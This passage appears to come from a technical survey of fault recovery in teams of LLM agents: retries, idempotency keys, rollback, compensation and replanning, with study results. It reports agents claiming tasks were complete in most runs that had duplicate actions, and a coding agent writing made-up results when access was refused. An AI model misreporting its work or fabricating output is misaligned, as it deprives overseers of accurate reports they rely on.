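| The connection changed the date | helps only if the message looks inconsistent | helps if the new copy arrives intact | helps if the new evidence arrives intact |
| The worker misread the date | helps only if the message looks inconsistent | repeats the mistake | helps if the new reading is right |
| The forum itself shows a wrong date | helps only if the message looks inconsistent | repeats the mistake | repeats the mistake |
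| The decision agent ignored a correct date | can help | does not help by itself | does not help by itself |

Zhou and colleagues likewise found that forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence preserved the error, while an independent lookup gave later agents correct information. In the protected Reddit runs with faults, the agent team always looked up the evidence again and adopted the new version 88.9% of the time.

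Looking something up again is also safer than repeating the whole task. In one example, the worker has already completed an action when the message about it loses some of its evidence. The protection rereads the result without repeating the action, which avoids a duplicate purchase if the action was to buy something.

The trial does not show how well fresh evidence corrects an agent's own misreading, because the injected faults damaged messages that the worker had written correctly. If the worker mistakes the date of the latest comment for the date of the post, it may do so again on a second visit. A program that reads the date field directly would avoid this error.

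## Trials of retries, rollback and replanning

A team of agents can safely look up a forum post twice, but not pay an invoice twice. When a failure interrupts an action like a payment, the team may not know whether the action took effect, so either repeating or skipping it could be a mistake.

### Methods of recovery

The table lists common recovery methods, ordered roughly from least to most intervention. An action is idempotent, or duplicate-safe, if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a component after repeated failures and tries again later. A saga is a series of actions that each have a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment.

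| Method | Fault it suits | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, then retries with growing delays | a brief outage or rate limit | repeats an action that already took effect |
| Duplicate-safe action | a lost confirmation | suppresses a second action that someone intended |
| Circuit breaker | a long outage | blocks calls after the component has recovered |
| Fallback component | a permanent fault in one tool or model | gives worse results without anyone noticing |
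| Checkpoint and rollback | damaged internal state | erases the memory of actions that really happened |
| Compensating action (saga) | a completed action that proves wrong | may itself fail, and cannot undo everything |
| Replanning | a blocked route to the goal | repeats finished work or drops a requirement |
| Partial answer with a stated gap | information that nobody can obtain | gives up when one more attempt would have worked |
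| Handover to a person | an uncertain or irreversible action | delays the task, and the person may not know either |

Most trials of these methods use single agents, and none of the trials below tests a circuit breaker.

### One payment and two workers

Suppose a supervisor tells Worker 1 to pay invoice 17. The worker sends the payment request, but no confirmation arrives, so the supervisor gives the task to Worker 2. Payment services often accept an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. If the service has already handled a request with that key, it returns the original result instead of paying again. The table assumes that in every case where Worker 2 attaches a key, Worker 1 had attached one too.

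| What Worker 2 does | Payments if only the confirmation went missing | Payments if the request never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry without a key | 2 | 1 |
| Retry with Worker 1's key | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a newly generated key | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

Only the original key gives the right result in both cases.

Some ways of generating keys do not survive a reassignment. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses the formula

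$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent ID},\ \text{action type},\ \text{payload},\ \text{time period}).$$

Worker 2 has a different agent ID, so it would generate a different key and the service would pay twice. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) instead computes the key from selected input fields and recognizes repeats for 24 hours by default. Two workers then generate the same key if they fill in those fields identically, but might not if one writes "Invoice 17" and the other "invoice no. 17". If the key covers too few fields, two genuine payments of the same amount to the same supplier could share a key, and the service would make only one of them. It is probably safest for the supervisor to create the key when it first assigns the task and include the same key in any reassignment.

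### How often agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 simulated runs. Single agents charged customers, sent emails, published posts and started software deployments. A ledger recorded every action that took effect, so the scoring did not depend on what the agents reported.

When an action took effect but its confirmation went missing, the six strongest models usually checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But when the request was delayed and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again.

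Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose a request without a key either has been lost or will take effect in ten minutes. Until then, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that would resend a lost request within those ten minutes will therefore also resend a late one, and the action will happen twice.

Waiting before the check works if the delay has a short, known limit. In a test where requests could take effect up to two hours late, waiting an hour raised the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 34% to 84%, but the average run took 50 minutes. When software attached keys automatically, the share was 94% and runs took 1.5 minutes.

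Only a few actions accepted keys in the original setup. When Li let every action accept one, duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9% across four models. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries where the first attempt had no key caused one. Agents changed the key in only two cases, for example by adding "retry1" to it, and both produced a duplicate. These agents had the original key in their histories. A replacement worker in a team would not have it unless another agent passed it on, so changed keys may be more common in teams.

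Software that automatically retried failed calls up to three times, without a check, lowered the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so a supervisor could not rely on its workers to report duplicates.

When an action offered no way to check its outcome, the strongest models asked a simulated human operator in 87% of runs and duplicated the action in 13%. For actions that they could check themselves but that accepted no key, the duplicate rate was about 30%. However, the simulated operator could see what had happened, and a real one may not be able to.

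### Why preventing a duplicate does not finish the task

An idempotency key can ensure that the team pays an invoice only once, but the team may still not know whether it has paid. Until it knows, it cannot safely mark the invoice as settled or tell the supplier that the money is coming.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this with a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. The full version records each action in a ledger before sending it and uses duplicate-safe keys. After a crash, it also checks whether the action took effect in the target system, a step called reconciliation. Xu compared it with three simpler runtimes and with versions that lacked some of these parts. The study injected ten types of fault in 7,513 trials on Windows and repeated them on Linux. The trials replayed 96 recorded model responses to 24 cases, so no model made decisions during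 them.

| Runtime | Repeated actions | Outcome unknown after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Each simpler version | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |

Without reconciliation, the runtime prevented every duplicate but never determined whether the interrupted action had taken effect. Removing the ledger and related functions caused no duplicates either, but in all 170 relevant trials the action took effect and the runtime had no final record of it. Successful recoveries fell from 300 out of 300 to 200.

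These results are consistent with Li's, whose proof assumes that the agent keeps sending the request with the same key until the service responds. Xu's runtime marks a repeated request for an unfinished action as ambiguous. In both studies, the task is complete only after somebody has queried the target system again and received a response.

The trials are closer to tests of a program than to a sample of real failures. Results of 0% or 100% are unsurprising when the same software handles the same few cases repeatedly. The number of duplicates, 117, also depends on the mix of actions. In a later test with lost or delayed responses, the simpler versions always duplicated new alerts and ticket updates. They never duplicated changes to a case's status, because the target rejected a change that had already happened.

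The full version completed about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved when the researcher made saving fail. This safeguard may be worth these drawbacks for a payment, but probably not for a forum search.

### Which tool faults a retry can fix

*AgentCheck* tested protection methods on its weakest agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how many of ten tests the agent passed for each type of fault. The agent passed a test if it handled the fault properly, for instance by reporting an outage instead of inventing a result.

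| Fault | No protection | Automatic retry |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 |
| Permission refused | 3 | 10 |
| Renamed or missing fields | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated data | 4 | 3 |
| Contradictory data | 6 | 7 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 |

Retries fixed the visible errors but did almost nothing for bad data, which does not trigger a retry. Combining all the protection methods raised the score for empty results to 7, but the score for outdated data stayed at 3.

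The perfect scores for retries depend on the fault injector changing only one response, which means the second attempt always reaches a working tool. That is realistic for a brief timeout, but an agent without permission to write a file will usually still lack it a second later. With ten tests per fault, some of the gains may also be luck. The unprotected agent passed eight server-error tests in one part of the study and five in another, and adding a filter meant to remove malicious instructions raised the second score to ten.

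In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, by contrast, 99.5% of the faults that occurred were permanent. The agents still finished more than 90% of their runs, but their average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

After a failed call, one framework switched to another tool 68% of the time. The other two stopped using tools in almost half of cases and answered with the information they already had. All three retried the same tool after about a fifth of failures. In 38 of the 450 runs with faults, an agent called a failing tool at least three times in a row, and in one run an agent retried 12 times in a row. In the reasoning records examined, no agent distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one.

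Switching tools could rarely have helped, because a permanent fault affected every tool call from then on. The best response was often a partial answer that clearly stated what was missing, but the scoring did not reward it. One agent said it could not reach the map search and offered to try another approach, but scored zero on every measure. Another did its unit conversions from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

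The study's evidence is too weak to support its subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". The two models it tested, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, kept about the same share of their fault-free scores, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.39 to 0.37. That interval is wide compared with the overall share kept, about 0.4, so either model could be much more fault-tolerant than the other.

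### Finding another route

Replanning can help only if another route exists. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that require several tools in sequence. In three quarters of the tasks, other tools can replace the one that fails. The rest have no replacement, so an agent facing a permanent fault succeeds by stopping properly.

The faults are either visible, such as an error message, or hidden, such as a plausible but wrong value. They affect either one call or every call to the tool. The researchers also tested a prompt that warned agents about possible failures. These are the percentages of tasks solved without and with the warning, for three of the nine models:

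| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 → 76 | 71 → 69 | 42 → 45 |
| Visible, temporary | 49 → 76 | 60 → 65 | 42 → 49 |
| Visible, permanent | 27 → 40 | 30 → 43 | 19 → 24 |
| Hidden, temporary | 6 → 28 | 7 → 43 | 3 → 10 |
| Hidden, permanent | 6 → 25 | 9 → 34 | 2 → 6 |

Hidden faults were by far the hardest, even when calling the same tool again would have returned the correct value. Without a warning, the agents mostly accepted the wrong value, so they did not look for another route. The warning raised Gemini's success with hidden, temporary faults about sixfold, although the paper's abstract describes replanning as a bottleneck that neither larger models nor prompting addresses. The warning did little for Qwen, and even the best result was far below performance without faults.

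### What a better error message can do

Woo and colleagues tested whether agents recover better when the same error is presented differently. They compared five forms on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. An error normally appears in the tool's response. In the form they chose, the failed call stays in the history, and a new user message repeats the error and adds one sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

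The position of the message affected how often Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after errors it could not fix. With the ordinary error, it stopped in 95% of cases. This rose to 100% when the researchers kept the failed call in the history and added the new message, but fell to 2% when they deleted the failed call and put the same guidance elsewhere.

On ToolMaze, the chosen form raised the success rate when errors were visible by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The chosen form made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks with both visible and hidden faults.

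One reason may be that the message affects only the next decision, while Loud/Quiet scores the final state after many decisions. The software also has to identify the type of error before it can advise the agent, and it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of the visible errors in ToolMaze. A hidden fault produces no error message to improve. A pass on ToolMaze does not always mean that the agent finished the task, because Woo and colleagues count stopping after a permanent fault as a pass.

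Stopping can still be valuable. In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new message, but in 7 of 12 without it. In the other 5, it wrote a file of made-up results.

Advice to retry would be dangerous in the payment example, because a timeout looks like a temporary error even if the payment went through. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend giving it only for actions that are safe to repeat.

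### Rollback and compensation

Rollback restores an earlier state of the agent but does not reverse payments. If the team returns to a checkpoint from before a payment, it loses its record of that payment and may pay again. Idempotency keys help only if the new request matches the original. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may reconstruct a slightly different request after a restore, which the server then treats as new. They also describe a security study of five frameworks that demonstrated double payments after a rollback.

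The record of outside actions therefore has to survive the rollback. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's history and working environment together, but keeps information from the abandoned attempt. According to Li, it replays the results of external calls from a log instead of making the calls again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes how a simple restore can also bring back an authorization that should have expired.

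Choosing the right checkpoint is also difficult. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically consistent checkpoint can contain a document that failed a check or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Restoring the latest checkpoint could then bring back the original mistake.

Compensation leaves the completed action in the record and adds another action to offset it. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to teams of agents. It stores the inputs, outputs and context of each action, so another agent can carry out the compensation if the original agent is unavailable. When a whole workflow fails, it uses a graph of dependencies between actions to run the compensations in order.

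*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) leaves compensation to a fixed program that logs every action. The paper argues that *SagaLLM* relies too much on planning by the language model, and that repeated replanning sometimes causes many unnecessary compensations. But if RAC's program finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. This is risky because the program could then treat a sent email like a harmless search.

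A team of agents can also take a compensating action based on a false belief. If a payment confirmation is lost, the team has to check whether the payment went through before requesting a refund. Li counts a duplicate payment as an error even if it is later refunded, because the customer had paid twice until then.

There is little evidence on how well these methods work in practice. *Always-On Agents* identifies 27 works on recovery, and none of them reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption, how much state it loses and how much time and computation it takes.

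### What changes in a team

A single agent keeps most of its internal state in one history. A team also has state in shared memory and in messages that other agents have already read. Suppose Worker 1 reports that the payment failed, and a correspondence agent emails the supplier to apologize for the delay. The team then learns that the payment went through. Correcting Worker 1's state is not enough, because the shared memory may still list the invoice as unpaid, and the supplier has already received a false message. The team needs a record of which agents used the withdrawn report, so that it can correct them and send the supplier a second email. Rolling back every agent would discard good work that didn't depend on the report.

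Reassigning the task is also risky because Worker 1 may still be running. It might retry the payment while Worker 2 is making it, and if each checks the account before the other's payment appears, both could pay. A shared key would prevent the duplicate payment. Without one, the supervisor would have to stop Worker 1, confirm that it has stopped and find out what happened to its last request before starting Worker 2.

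Retries can also multiply. If the software that sends requests makes three attempts per call, each worker makes the call three times in all, and the supervisor tries three workers in turn, one failed payment can send $3^3 = 27$ requests to a service that is already struggling. Allowing retries at only one level and setting a total limit for each task can prevent this. If all the workers shared a circuit breaker, they also wouldn't each have to discover the same outage, but a false alarm would stop the whole team.
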